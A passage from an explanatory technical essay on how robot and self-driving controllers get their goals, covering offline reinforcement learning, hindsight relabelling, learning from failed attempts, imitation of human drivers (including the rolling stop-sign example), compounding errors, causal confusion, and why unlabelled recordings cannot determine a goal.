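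The weak point of the equation is the maximum. An action that nobody tried, or that somebody tried once with luck, can have an estimate far above its true value, and the maximum picks out exactly such errors. The sepsis policy that withheld treatment from the sickest patients had this fault. Conservative methods therefore lower the estimate for actions with little data behind them. To see the effect on the example, subtract $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the value of an action with $n$ recordings:

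| Episodes recorded | A after the penalty | B after the penalty | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (90 A, 10 B) | 0.695 | 0.684 | A |
| 1,000 (900 A, 100 B) | 0.767 | 0.900 | B |

With 100 episodes, the cautious method still chooses the familiar action, although B succeeded all ten times. That is reasonable, because ten successes are weak evidence. But a conservative method will therefore adopt a rare good action only after many recordings of it.

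Researchers disagreed for some years about whether offline reinforcement learning outperforms imitation. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) studied when it does in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* If the data come from a perfect expert and the controller will start from the same situations, no method improves on imitation in the worst case. The losses come from situations missing from the data, where any method's choice is a guess.

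Value estimation has an advantage over imitation if the controller starts from different situations, or if only a few moments in the task are critical. The researchers give the example of a robot crossing open ground to a narrow tunnel. The reward shows that many directions are acceptable on the open ground, but imitation trains the controller to match the expert's exact path there too. Along a cliff edge, every step is critical, and the advantage disappears.

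The largest gain in their analysis comes from imperfect data. Their guarantee for imitating an expert worsens in proportion to the length of the task. For offline learning from noisy attempts, it worsens only with the square root of the length, provided the attempts cover the situations a good controller would meet. They tested this on simulated robot arms, among other tasks. The figures are success rates, and the noisy data sets, which include failed attempts, are as large as the expert ones.

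| Task | Imitation, expert data | CQL, expert data, untuned | CQL, expert data, tuned | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, then grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, then grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, then grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Changing the data helped more than changing the method. On the last task, tuned CQL went from 23.5% to 85.7% when noisy attempts replaced the expert's. Tuning also matters, as the untuned column shows, and Kumar and colleagues say that offline reinforcement learning generally does worse than imitation until someone tunes it. Imitation also beat it on a door-opening task with human demonstrations, by 86.3% to 79.1%. For every task, the designers had written the success test into the simulator beforehand, so grading another thousand failures took almost no extra work.

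On real robots, people often have to assign the rewards. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) studied how to use recordings that include the actions but lack rewards. They gave every unlabeled step the lowest possible reward, zero, and trained as usual. This mislabels every success in the unlabeled data, but in simulated locomotion, navigation and manipulation it often beat methods that first learn to predict the missing rewards.

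In the A/B example, false labels are harmless if raters grade a random half of the episodes and the rest get zero. The average for A falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the average for B from 1.0 to 0.5, so the method still picks B. But the zeros lower the average more for whichever option raters grade less often. If they grade half of the A episodes and only a fifth of the B episodes, B's average falls to 0.2 and the method picks A.

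Yu and colleagues derive a similar trade-off. Having too little data causes an error that grows with the square of the task's length, and extra recordings reduce it. False zeros add an error that grows only in proportion to the length. The method therefore suits long tasks with a small graded set and a very large ungraded one. It can worsen performance when the ungraded set is not much larger than the graded one, and Yu and colleagues lessen this effect by giving more weight to ungraded steps that look useful. The criterion still comes from whoever graded the small set, and the zeros extend it to recordings that nobody has judged.

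Three of the paper's six authors, Chelsea Finn, Karol Hausman and Sergey Levine, later worked on the robot system $\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$. There, they and their colleagues took the more laborious approach of getting an outcome label for every attempt.

### Relabelling an episode with the state it reached

Suppose someone tells a parking program to put the car in bay 5, and it puts the car in bay 7. A recording of this attempt counts as a failure for bay 5, but it shows how to reach bay 7. In hindsight relabelling, the trainer copies the recording, changes the stated goal to "bay 7", and marks the copy as a success. The controller, written $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, takes the goal $g$ as part of its input, so it can learn from the copy and still aim for bay 5 when asked. Training on many such copies teaches it to reach many places, including some that nobody requested during recording.

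Nobody has to grade these episodes, because the final state serves as the goal and also shows that the goal was reached. People still decide which features of a state count as the goal. If the goal specifies only the bay number, a car parked across the line still counts as a success. At run time, the user has to specify the state they want. The technique dates from a 2017 paper by Andrychowicz and colleagues. Yu and colleagues count it among the methods that work only if the task is to reach a goal state.

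That restriction matters for driving because the law concerns what the car does on the way to its final position. In the 1,000 approaches to the stop sign, every car ends up on the far side of the junction, so relabelling by final position marks all 900 rolls and 100 full stops as equal successes. A collision is also a state, so relabelling can turn a crash into a valid training example of reaching the crash site, a goal no user should request.

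Relabelling doesn't remove luck either. In the A/B example, it turns the 180 failures into successes at reaching some other state. A trainer who keeps only the relabelled copies loses the evidence that A sometimes fails. Keeping the originals preserves that evidence, but to use it the trainer needs a method that learns from failures, such as value estimation.

### A robot that learns from its own attempts

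The robotics company Physical Intelligence combined several of these methods in $\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a system for household and factory work. It is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. The company first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations with many kinds of robot, then had a two-armed robot practise folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes.

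Each practice episode gets one label, success or failure. The team turned this into a reward of −1 for every step, 0 at a successful end and a large penalty at a failed one. A second network, the value function, predicts the total reward still to come from the current camera images. For an attempt that is going well, that total is minus the number of steps left. The team trained the value function to match the remaining reward in the recorded episodes.

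The value function lets the team grade each action by its advantage, meaning how much better things went than predicted:

$$A(o_t,a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+49} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t).$$

Suppose the value function predicts 300 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 200. The advantage is −50 − 200 + 300 = 50, because the robot has saved 50 steps. If it predicts 280 instead of 200, the advantage is −30, and the robot has lost time, perhaps by dropping a sleeve.

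The program then adds "Advantage: positive" to the main network's input if the advantage exceeds a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The team usually sets the threshold so that about 40% of the practice data count as positive. The main network learns by imitation from all the data, good and bad, and at run time it always receives "Advantage: positive". This resembles the Decision Transformer, except that the input specifies an action that improved matters.

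Whether this overcomes luck depends on how the team computes the advantage. In the A/B example, with success worth 1, the predicted value before the choice is 0.82. If actions are graded by the final result, an A that succeeds by luck gets the same advantage as B, +0.18, so a request for positive actions again returns A 88% of the time. The team uses this kind of whole-episode estimate for the initial training and describes it as noisier than the 50-step estimate. The 50-step estimate can do better when the result of A is still open after 50 steps. The value function then predicts 0.80, so the advantage is −0.02 and A is marked negative.

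In some practice episodes, an expert who sees that the robot is likely to fail takes over by remote control and shows it how to recover. The team marks every correction as positive, assuming that experts always correct well. The corrections mainly fix large mistakes, while the robot's own graded attempts improve details such as speed.

Practice more than doubled successful completions per hour on varied laundry and espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate on both. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. Training used modest amounts of data; the espresso task, for example, used 414 unaided attempts and 429 with corrections. On T-shirts and shorts, the robot practised without corrections, and two rounds of 300 attempts raised its hourly output by 50%.

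Amin and colleagues also compared learning methods on the T-shirt data. Advantage-weighted regression, which imitates actions more strongly the higher their advantage, reached a reasonable success rate but produced a slower robot. The team describes this method as, in effect, filtered imitation. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, did not perform well on this stored data either.

The ordinary T-shirt task requires the robot to fold and stack the shirt within 200 seconds. In a separate, stricter experiment, the collar also had to face up, and each episode began with the shirt in a position from which the earlier controller often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this improvement came from reinforcement learning alone, without any corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same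 experiment. The result still shows that a new success rule can change a specific habit within about a thousand attempts, though it is less clear how much of the change came from the outcome labels.

People supply the success criterion in this system at several points. Engineers set the time limits and the penalty for each step before practice began. Human raters judged the episodes on several measures of quality, and the team combined these ratings into one label. Experts made corrections during the attempts, and staff reset the scene between them. A car cannot learn by failing on public roads, so it would need a simulator or recordings of other drivers' crashes.

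### What failures add

A failed episode shows what preceded failure, but not what the robot should have done. It is still useful in the A/B example, because all 180 failures followed A. In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) use this kind of contrast by training one action generator on successful episodes and another on failed ones. At run time, they push the robot's movements away from what the failure generator produces. With the A/B data, the failure generator would produce only A, so the push would favour B.

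The simplest way to add failures is to label each recording with its result and then ask the controller for success. In *FailPatch*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this method as a comparison on four simulated tasks, such as stacking bowls. They started with $\pi_{0.5}$, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, which they had trained on 50 tasks. They ran it on each of the four test tasks until they had 50 successes and 50 failures per task. The table gives the average success rate over 100 trials per task.

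| Training after the common start | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 49.50% |
| More imitation of successful demonstrations | 52.75% |
| Attempts marked true or false by episode | 40.75% |
| Attempts marked true or false by segment | 46.00% |
| PPO, with fresh attempts | 55.75% |
| FailPatch | 60.50% |

Labeling whole episodes made the robot perform worse than it did without further training, plausibly because most failed attempts begin well, so the label "false" also covers good early movements. Labeling short segments separately recovered more than half of the lost performance. The contrast with $\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$, which also learned from labeled attempts, suggests that grading individual actions matters. However, that system also had more practice data and human corrections, so we can't tell from this comparison which factor was responsible.

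FailPatch leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small add-on that can adjust the network's internal signals before they become movements. The add-on learns which adjustments lead to sensible actions from successful demonstrations, and learns when to intervene from the robot's own attempts. Learning when to intervene requires knowing when each failure began, so the researchers had GPT-5.5, a general-purpose AI model, locate that moment in the recorded images. On 200 failed episodes, its answer was within one segment of a human's for 80% and within two for 95%. People set the success test for each task before the attempts, while a model trained for other purposes judged afterwards where the failed ones had gone wrong. On a physical robot, the method raised the average success rate over three tasks by 16.7 percentage points.

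A simulator can locate a failure directly, since it has the exact position of every object. *Where Success Breaks* (Chen, Cao and Shou, 2026) divides a task into stages, such as grasping and placing, and tests whether each one was completed. If an attempt fails, the failed stage gets a reward of zero, and the completed stages get a reward $c$ between 0 and 1 that reflects how far the robot progressed. Each stage's reward $r$ is converted to a label $y = 2r - 1$, and training reinforces movements with a positive label and discourages those with a negative one.

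Under this rule, a robot that gets 70% of the way through the task has its completed stages reinforced with $y = 0.4$. A robot that gets 30% of the way has its completed stages discouraged with $y = -0.4$, even if it grasped the object perfectly. The engineers' choice of how much each stage counts therefore determines whether training reinforces or discourages a good grasp that is followed by an early failure.

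The researchers trained the controller in simulation and tested it on a real arm. With $\pi_{0.5}$ as the starting model, the robot succeeded in 84.4% of trials under familiar conditions and 72.2% under changed lighting, background and object positions. PPO, which used only the final result, scored 3.3 and 4.4 points lower. Each score comes from 90 trials, so these gaps are only three and four trials and could easily be due to chance. The experiment is stronger evidence for training in simulation than for the stage-by-stage labels.

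Outcome labels can also train a component that predicts failure, without changing the controller. In *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) use human operators' failed attempts, which robot projects usually discard. Their planner learns to predict how likely each step of a plan is to lead to success, and drops unpromising plans before the robot moves. An attempt counts as a success if it reaches the target state, and as a failure if it violates the instruction or ends in a state from which the robot cannot recover.

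In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, Landeg and Tambe (2026) use the prediction while the robot is moving. They ran three existing controllers in simulation, labelled every frame with the result of its episode, and trained a small network to predict failure from the controller's internal signals. When the predicted probability of failure passes a threshold, the arm moves back along its recent path and the unchanged controller tries again. On a set of long tasks, this cut failures by 19% to 48%. The weakest controller's success rate rose from 61.0% to 68.4%.

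Collecting the failures takes longer as controllers improve. The weakest controller produced 3,464 failures in 20,000 episodes, while the strongest produced 676 in 14,000. False alarms, which interrupt attempts that would have succeeded, also do more harm as controllers improve. On one set of easier tasks, the strongest controller succeeded 124 times for every failure. Landeg and Tambe calculate that spoiling 1% of those successes would outweigh rescuing every failure.

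## Imitating behaviour that nobody has graded

Most driving logs have no outcome labels, and behaviour cloning does not need any. It adjusts the network to make the recorded actions $a_i$ as probable as possible, given the observations $o_i$:

$$\max_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the network gives to action $a$ after observation $o$. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best solution makes each action's probability match how often the recorded drivers took it in that situation. The objective therefore contains a goal, to do what the recorded drivers would do. Nobody had to write this goal down, but it doesn't include safety or obeying the law, so the controller drives safely and legally only to the extent that the recorded drivers did.

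The driver's destination is also missing from the data. Without it, a network can only learn how often drivers went left or right at a fork, so many driving systems also take a route as input. The route is a small goal specification that the user supplies.

Some driving networks output a path instead of probabilities, and training reduces the distance between this path and the recorded one. According to *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), an article from the self-driving research lab KE:SAI, scoring paths by this distance can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the recorded car drives at 15 metres per second. A path that stays in the lane but is 10% slower falls 6 metres behind over four seconds, for an average error of 3 metres. A path that keeps the right speed but drifts steadily off the road, ending 4 metres to the side, has an average error of only 2 metres.

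### Common mistakes and rare correct actions

In the 1,000 approaches to the stop sign, 900 drivers rolled across the line and 100 stopped fully. Let $q$ be the probability that the network gives to a roll. Training maximises

$$900 \ln q + 100 \ln (1-q),$$

which peaks where $900/q = 100/(1-q)$, so $q = 0.9$. How the car then drives depends on how it turns probabilities into actions. If it always takes the likeliest action, it never stops fully. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, it stops fully one time in ten. A network that predicts the speed at the line by least squares would output the average, which is 4.5 km/h if the rolling drivers cross at 5 km/h, and that is a rolling stop as well.

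Training would make even a network that started out obeying the law stop doing so, because a network that gives full stops a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 4.15, compared with 0.33 for the fitted network. Collecting a million approaches with the same mix of drivers would not help, because it would only make the estimate of 0.9 more precise.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), who head Mobileye, build a general argument on this example in *Autonomous decisions*. They write that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave rolling stops as an example of behaviour that had to be removed from the training data. They conclude that end-to-end learning has moved hand-written code into the preparation of data, where bugs may be harder to find. Their slides list queue-cutting and reckless driving as other behaviour a network would copy. They compare the problem with that of chatbots, whose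 developers add human feedback because a reward can separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

Mobileye competes with Tesla and sells systems that use its own safety formula to make that separation, but the stop-sign arithmetic is correct regardless of who presents it. The slides give three examples but no indication of how common they are, so they don't establish how much of driving resembles the stop sign.

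The argument applies when most recorded drivers make the same mistake in situations that look the same to the network. If 900 drivers had stopped and 100 had rolled through, a car that takes the most likely action would always stop, and would drive better than the people it learned from. Mistakes that differ from driver to driver can also disappear. If one driver in 50 drifts left while reading a message and another drifts right, the most likely path still runs down the middle of the lane. Imitation can therefore remove occasional lapses, but the car will always repeat a mistake that most drivers make.

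An engineer can change the result by selecting the data, but making a full stop the likeliest action means deleting at least 801 of the 900 rolls. If the car instead picks actions at random, in proportion to how often they appear in the data, and should roll at most once in 100 approaches, only one roll can stay. Keeping all the rolls and counting each full stop 891 times would have the same effect. Like any outcome label, this selection needs a criterion. Speed is enough to identify a roll, but an engineer would have to define rudeness before finding every clip in which a driver cut rudely into a queue.

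Giving the network more context also changes the result. Suppose a car was approaching on the crossing road in 100 of the 1,000 recordings, and 80 of the 100 full stops happened in those recordings. A network that can see the other car gives a full stop a probability of 0.8 with cross traffic and about 0.02 without it. Because it takes the most likely action, it stops for cross traffic, when stopping matters most for safety, but still breaks the law when the crossing road is empty.

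An engineer could also tell the network during training who was driving. If five people made all 100 full stops, the engineer could then give the trained network one of their names at every junction. This avoids deleting the rolling stops, but somebody needs a criterion for choosing which driver to imitate.

### Errors that compound

Imitation can fail even if every recorded driver behaved perfectly, because the network's own small errors take it to places where no recorded driver went. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this in 2010. Suppose a network makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, as long as it is in situations that the expert visited. After its first mistake it is in an unfamiliar situation, and in the worst case it does everything wrong until the end of the drive. In a drive of $T$ steps, a first mistake at step $t$ costs at most $T-t+1$ bad steps, so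 the expected number of bad steps is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; \varepsilon T^2.$$

On a one-minute drive with ten decisions per second and one mistake per 10,000 decisions, a car that recovered from each mistake at once would average 0.06 bad decisions. A car that never recovered would average up to 18. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first number and quadruples the second.

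Real cars usually fall between these cases. On a straight road, a network that drifts a little tends to steer back. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that junctions are much harder. It tested six published driving models on 269 turns in three simulators that reconstruct real streets from recordings. The models completed 36% of the turns on average, while the recorded human drives passed 88% to 100%, depending on the simulator. Yet four of these models had planned 86% to 95% of turns successfully on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short plans made from or near a human driver's recorded positions. In the simulators, the cars that failed most often left the road or ran into something beside it. They hit another vehicle in only one in ten failed turns.

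One of the models planned paths that strayed from the human driver's more often after its own driving had changed the situations it met. Its plan left a one-metre corridor around the human path in 2% to 3% of frames when it started from the driver's positions inside a junction, and in 12% when it continued from positions it had reached by itself.

Gao and colleagues then rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction. This made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed, but only when the rotation was towards one side. Shifting the car sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs. On turns that models had failed, rotating each plan to cancel the car's heading error made 36 of 71 attempts succeed. Rotating the plans by the same angles in random directions made three succeed. The models failed these turns because they corrected small heading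 errors too little, but the researchers could not determine why the corrections were too small.

In 2011, Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, proposed a remedy called DAgger, for "dataset aggregation". The trainer fits a network to the expert's recordings, lets the network drive, and records the situations it gets into. The expert says what to do in each of them. The trainer adds these answers to the data, fits the network again, and repeats. If repairing a single mistake takes at most $u$ bad steps, the expected number of bad steps grows only in proportion to $u\varepsilon T$. In the example above, with $u = 5$, the expected number is 0.3 instead of 18.

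DAgger needs an expert to say what to do in thousands of situations that the expert did not choose. People find it hard to say from a video how far they would have turned the wheel, so engineers often use a program instead. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lao Siji*, a paper from the same group. They used openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model that follows a lane but can't turn at junctions. They trained it on human recordings, then let it drive in simulation over five rounds. A program with access to the map computed a smooth path from the car's position back to the place in the lane where the human had driven. If the car was more than 5 metres or 60 degrees off course, the program returned no path.

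On the group's turn benchmark, openpilot passed 19% of the turns in the simulator used for training. Training on human recordings raised this to 51%, and the rounds of correction raised it to 76%. In two other simulators, where the group did no training, the final rates were 56% and 47%, up from 11% and 3%. Leaving out the corrected situations lowered the rates by 9 to 15 percentage points, so part of the gain comes directly from them.

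Pushing the car off course on purpose was less useful. In a further experiment, Gao and colleagues pushed the car sideways at junctions and trained its network on the return to course. The network then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a network trained for equally long without the new data. But it completed no more turns by itself in any of the three simulators, and completed fewer in one.

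### Learning from by-products of an action

This was partly because the network had learned to rely on its route input. When the researchers displaced the route by 1.75 metres, the planned path moved by 38% of that distance, twice as much as for the comparison network. One simulator's route lay metres away from the lane at corners, and the car followed it. Of 12 turns that the earlier network had driven cleanly in that simulator, the retrained network drove two cleanly with the supplied route and 11 with an accurate route.

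Training favours any cue that predicts the recorded action, even one that would mislead the car on the road. The clearest example is the previous action. Suppose a one-minute recording contains 600 decisions, and the driver brakes once, for three seconds. A rule that repeats the previous action is right 598 times, missing only the start and end of the braking, but a car that drives by this rule never brakes.

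Engineers call this the copycat problem, a form of causal confusion in which a network treats an effect of an action as its cause. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine illustrated it in 2019 with the example of a brake light on the dashboard. A network that receives images of the light may learn to brake when the light is on, although it comes on because the driver is braking.

The car's speed can mislead a network in the same way. As KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) explains, most recorded driving is uneventful, so the current speed largely predicts the future speed. A network that relies on this keeps going at the same speed and brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. In recordings of a car approaching a stop sign, the car is already slowing down, and the network can learn to use that as its reason to slow down. When the network drives by itself, it may never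 start slowing down.

Route inputs also provide a shortcut. Engineers often give the network target points, which mark positions further along the intended route. Jaeger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models*, showed that networks learn to use these points to recover from steering errors. This helps keep errors from compounding when the points lie on the road, but the network also steers towards points that lie off it. *LEAD* (2025) reports that this bias persists despite earlier remedies, and traces it largely to route information that is too sparse and poorly integrated into the network.

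To keep the network from relying too heavily on the speed and the target points, KE:SAI withholds them until it can do without them. The network first learns to recognise objects and road areas without either input. It then learns to drive using the speed. In the last stage it also receives three target points, 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead, but the training program hides each one with a probability of 91%. All three are therefore missing from about 75% of the examples ($0.91^3 \approx 0.75$), in which the network must drive using only the camera and the speed.

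The stage without target points has a problem at forks, where drivers may go either way. A network that minimises squared error would average the two paths and drive between the lanes. KE:SAI uses a method that can represent both paths and choose one.

These measures make the car a better imitator by making it harder to predict the recorded action for the wrong reason, but none of them specifies what counts as good driving. The training loss is a poor guide to whether they have worked. When Gao and colleagues trained their openpilot network for longer on human recordings, its predictions matched the recorded paths more closely than those of any comparable version, but it also had the largest increase in at-fault failures.

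### What engineers add to imitation

Waymo, the robotaxi company, ran into both technical failures early on. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale found that 30 million examples of expert driving were not enough for plain imitation to handle complex situations. They added examples with the car shifted from its recorded position, and hid its past motion in half of the training examples. They also added penalties for collisions and leaving the road. With these changes, the network handled such situations in simulation and drove a real car at a test facility. The shifted examples and hidden motion still serve the original goal of driving as people do, while the penalties add the goal of avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The shifted examples also make the penalties more useful, because expert drivers almost never crash.

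In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Yiren Lu, Justin Fu and colleagues, also at Waymo, trained a controller on more than 100,000 miles of city driving. They combined imitation with reinforcement learning, using a simple reward that penalised collisions and leaving the road. Imitation alone did well in easy situations that the recordings covered thoroughly, but adding the reward cut failures in the most difficult situations by more than 38%. NVIDIA now offers software that puts an imitation-trained model into a simulator and improves it with rewards that the user defines.

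KE:SAI's recipe of November 2026 is evidence that imitation can be improved further than these results suggest. The lab trained its network on about 1,800 hours of public recordings, in under a day on a single machine with eight processors. It reports that the network outperforms two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo model in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator. NVIDIA trained the first version on 80,000 hours of its own curated data, about 44 times as much. KE:SAI also reports that its network matches the best published imitation-only models across six benchmarks, using the same parameters on each. Apart from the target points, the recipe adds no driving goal to imitation, so the improvement comes from better training on ungraded behaviour.

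KE:SAI also helps to organise the AlpaSim competition, so outside measurements are valuable. Gao and colleagues tested a network from the same KE:SAI project, and it completed 54%, 41% and 51% of the turns in the three simulators. It scored 0.774 out of 1 on a general test of 433 scenes in AlpaSim. They say the network had extra closed-loop training, whereas KE:SAI says it trained its November network by imitation only, so these figures may be for a different version.

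Gao and colleagues' own network scored 0.907 on the same test, and they measured what each of its ingredients contributes. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres or more from the route. Otherwise the score depends on how far the car gets compared with the recorded human driver. The team tested most of the changes below with three training runs each, and treats differences of less than 0.020 between those results as noise.

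| Ingredient removed | Change in score | Goal that the ingredient states |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections from the map program | −0.117 | Return smoothly to the human's place in the lane |
| Recordings with a shifted car position | −0.063 | None beyond the human's path |
| Memory of the route | −0.042 | Where to go |
| Penalty for passing within 0.3 m of a road edge or vehicle | −0.007 | A minimum distance |
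| Speed rule for the vehicle ahead | −0.150 | A limit on speed |

A hand-written rule contributes the most, by limiting the car's speed according to the estimated position and speed of the vehicle in front. Without it, the car caused front collisions in 76 scenes instead of 15. The rounds of correction reduced steering failures from 56 scenes to 16 but left front collisions at 15, which is unsurprising because the map program never issued a command to brake. The penalty for passing too close shows no benefit in the table, only because the corrections already have the same effect. In an earlier version without the corrections, adding situations supervised by this penalty raised the score by 0.111.

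Training the network to imitate the human recordings directly in these simulated scenes lowered the score by 0.071. A car that has arrived early or off course meets different traffic from the human driver, so the human's recorded action no longer fits the situation. The network in the table still uses the human's position within the lane as a guide, but its own plan and the speed rule determine the timing.

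A stated goal does not prevent compounding errors if the network trains only on recorded situations. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to propose several paths and choose among them by predicted scores for qualities such as safety, comfort and efficiency. It scored 93.7 on the first version of NAVSIM, the highest of the tested models, but in AlpaSim it scored 0.349 and failed half of the scenes. The unfamiliar simulator explains part of this gap, but the network had also never practised recovering from its own errors.

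Other researchers train a network to imitate a program instead of a human. In *DriveZero*, a program with full knowledge of the simulated traffic learns to drive by reinforcement learning, and a network that uses only cameras then imitates it. The program averaged 93.57 on the nuPlan planning benchmark, more than a replay of the human drives. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues report in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* that controllers trained entirely on synthetic driving came close to the best results on such benchmarks. Researchers define good driving when they write the rewards for reinforcement learning, so a network that imitates the resulting program indirectly learns a goal that they specified.

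Neither of the tests by Gao and colleagues can settle Mobileye's complaint about common mistakes. A car can pass their turn benchmark after running a red light, and the AlpaSim score ignores traffic lights. A car that rolled through every stop sign without hitting anything could get full marks on both. The driving code that KE:SAI (2025) released with *LEAD* included a hand-written rule for slowing down at stop signs. KE:SAI switched it off by default 12 days after the release, without recording a reason in the change log. The network in that project learned from a program that drives in a simulator, and engineers can write such a program to stop at every sign.

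## What unlabelled data can teach a controller

An imitation learner takes its goal from the people or programs it copies, but some recordings contain no behaviour worth copying. A robot arm may have moved at random for a week, or a test car may have tried every combination of brake and steering on an empty track. Such recordings also lack outcome labels, but a controller can still learn a lot about how the world works from the states and actions they contain.

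### What the recordings yield

Networks that learn to predict hidden parts of their data form internal descriptions, called features, of things like edges, wheels or the direction of a movement. In *Unsupervised learning*, an article for the AI company DeepMind, Graves and Clancy (2019) give two reasons why these features should be useful. An image or video has far more structure than a label such as "dog" or a 1 for success, so most of what a network learns has to come from the data rather than the label. A network that only learns to name the main object in a photograph may ignore the background, which another task might need.

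Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) at Meta tried this on a large scale with video in *V-JEPA 2*. They hid patches in more than a million hours of internet clips and trained a network to predict its own description of the missing patches. They then froze the network and used human labels only to train a small classifier on its features. The classifier correctly named 77.3% of the actions in a benchmark of short clips that test the understanding of motion. People's views about which videos matter still influenced the network's training, because the team picked YouTube scenes that resembled existing collections of action videos. This selection raised average accuracy by 1.4 points in a comparison.

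Recordings that include actions can also train a world model, which lets a program compare the likely results of several actions before taking one. They can train a set of skills too, using a controller with an extra input $z$ whose value selects the behaviour. In *Diversity Is All You Need* (2018), Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues rewarded simulated robots only for making these behaviours easy to tell apart. The robots learned to run forwards, run backwards and do somersaults, but the training did not rank them.

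A model that assigns probabilities to observations can also detect unusual situations, by raising an alarm when the probability falls below a threshold. Graves and Clancy give payment fraud detection as an example. The alarm is not fully reliable. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018 that some image models gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the pictures of animals and vehicles they were trained on. Even a perfect detector would find only rare situations, which are not necessarily bad, and an engineer would still have to decide what the car should do when the alarm sounds.

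### Why the recordings cannot choose a goal

None of these products specifies what the controller should achieve, and a short proof shows that more recordings would not change this. Suppose the recordings reveal exactly how the world responds to every action. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of controller $\pi$ under reward $r$, and let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest values of $J_r(\pi)$ that any controller can achieve. If we replace $r$ with $-r$, every controller's expected total reward changes sign, and the highest achievable value becomes $-m$.

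A controller's shortfall is the best achievable value minus its own. Adding its shortfalls under the two rewards gives

$$\underbrace{\big(M - J_r(\pi)\big)}_{\text{shortfall under } r} + \underbrace{\big(-m + J_r(\pi)\big)}_{\text{shortfall under } -r} = M - m.$$

One or both of the shortfalls must therefore be at least half of $M - m$. The recordings are the same under both rewards, so a training method that uses only the recordings produces the same controller for both. If the method makes random choices, the result holds for its average shortfalls. More recordings do not help, because $M - m$ depends on the world and the reward, not on the amount of data.

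The proof assumes that whatever produced the recordings would have acted the same way under either reward. This is true of an arm that moves at random, but not of a person pursuing a goal, because the person's behaviour gives clues about the goal.

For example, suppose a controller starts in the middle of a corridor, three steps from the exit at each end. It receives +1 for leaving by the east exit, −1 for leaving by the west exit, and 0 if it never leaves. The gap between the best and worst values is 2.

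| Controller | Value under $r$ | Shortfall under $r$ | Shortfall under $-r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk east | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Walk west | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Toss a coin, then walk | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay put | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A world model trained on ten thousand random walks in this corridor would learn the entire layout and which way each motor command moves the robot, but not which exit is the good one. Once someone supplies that one bit, the controller can walk straight out on its first attempt. A robot given only the instruction to leave by the east exit would still have to learn how its motors work. Recordings of this kind can therefore greatly reduce how much people have to specify, but not to zero.

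### The objection that real goals are not arbitrary

Nobody wants a car that seeks out collisions, so one could object that the reversed reward is unrealistic. To test this, the proof can be extended to any two rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, with best achievable values $M_1$ and $M_2$. The two shortfalls of any controller then add up to at least

$$M_1 + M_2 - \max_{\pi} J_{r_1+r_2}(\pi).$$

Suppose that two people disagree about the stop sign but agree about crashes:

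| Result | Value to a law-abiding passenger | Value to a hurried passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 11 | 10 |
| Roll without a crash | 10 | 11 |
| Crash | 0 | 0 |

The best values add up to 22, but the best combined value is 21, so the shortfalls add up to at least 1. For the law-abiding passenger's goal and its exact opposite, the shortfalls would add up to 11. The problem is therefore smaller than in the proof's worst case when people's goals mostly agree, and the objection is right on this point. A designer can avoid most of the loss by building in the shared part of the goal.

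But the designer has to know the shared part and build it in. The table ranks a crash below a roll because both passengers do, and no recording of braking distances contains that ranking. A general preference for simple goals would not provide it either, because $-r$ is as simple as $r$ apart from a minus sign. Even with that ranking built in, the recordings don't determine whether to stop fully or roll.

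### Planning towards a picture

V-JEPA 2 shows where people supply the goal in a working system. In a second stage of training, Assran and colleagues turned their video network into V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model for a robot arm, using less than 62 hours of recordings of people steering an arm by remote control. The team calls these recordings "unlabeled" because it ignored any notes on the reward, the task or whether the attempt had succeeded. The recordings did include the gripper's position in every frame. The team treated the changes in position as actions and used them as an input for prediction rather than as behaviour to copy.

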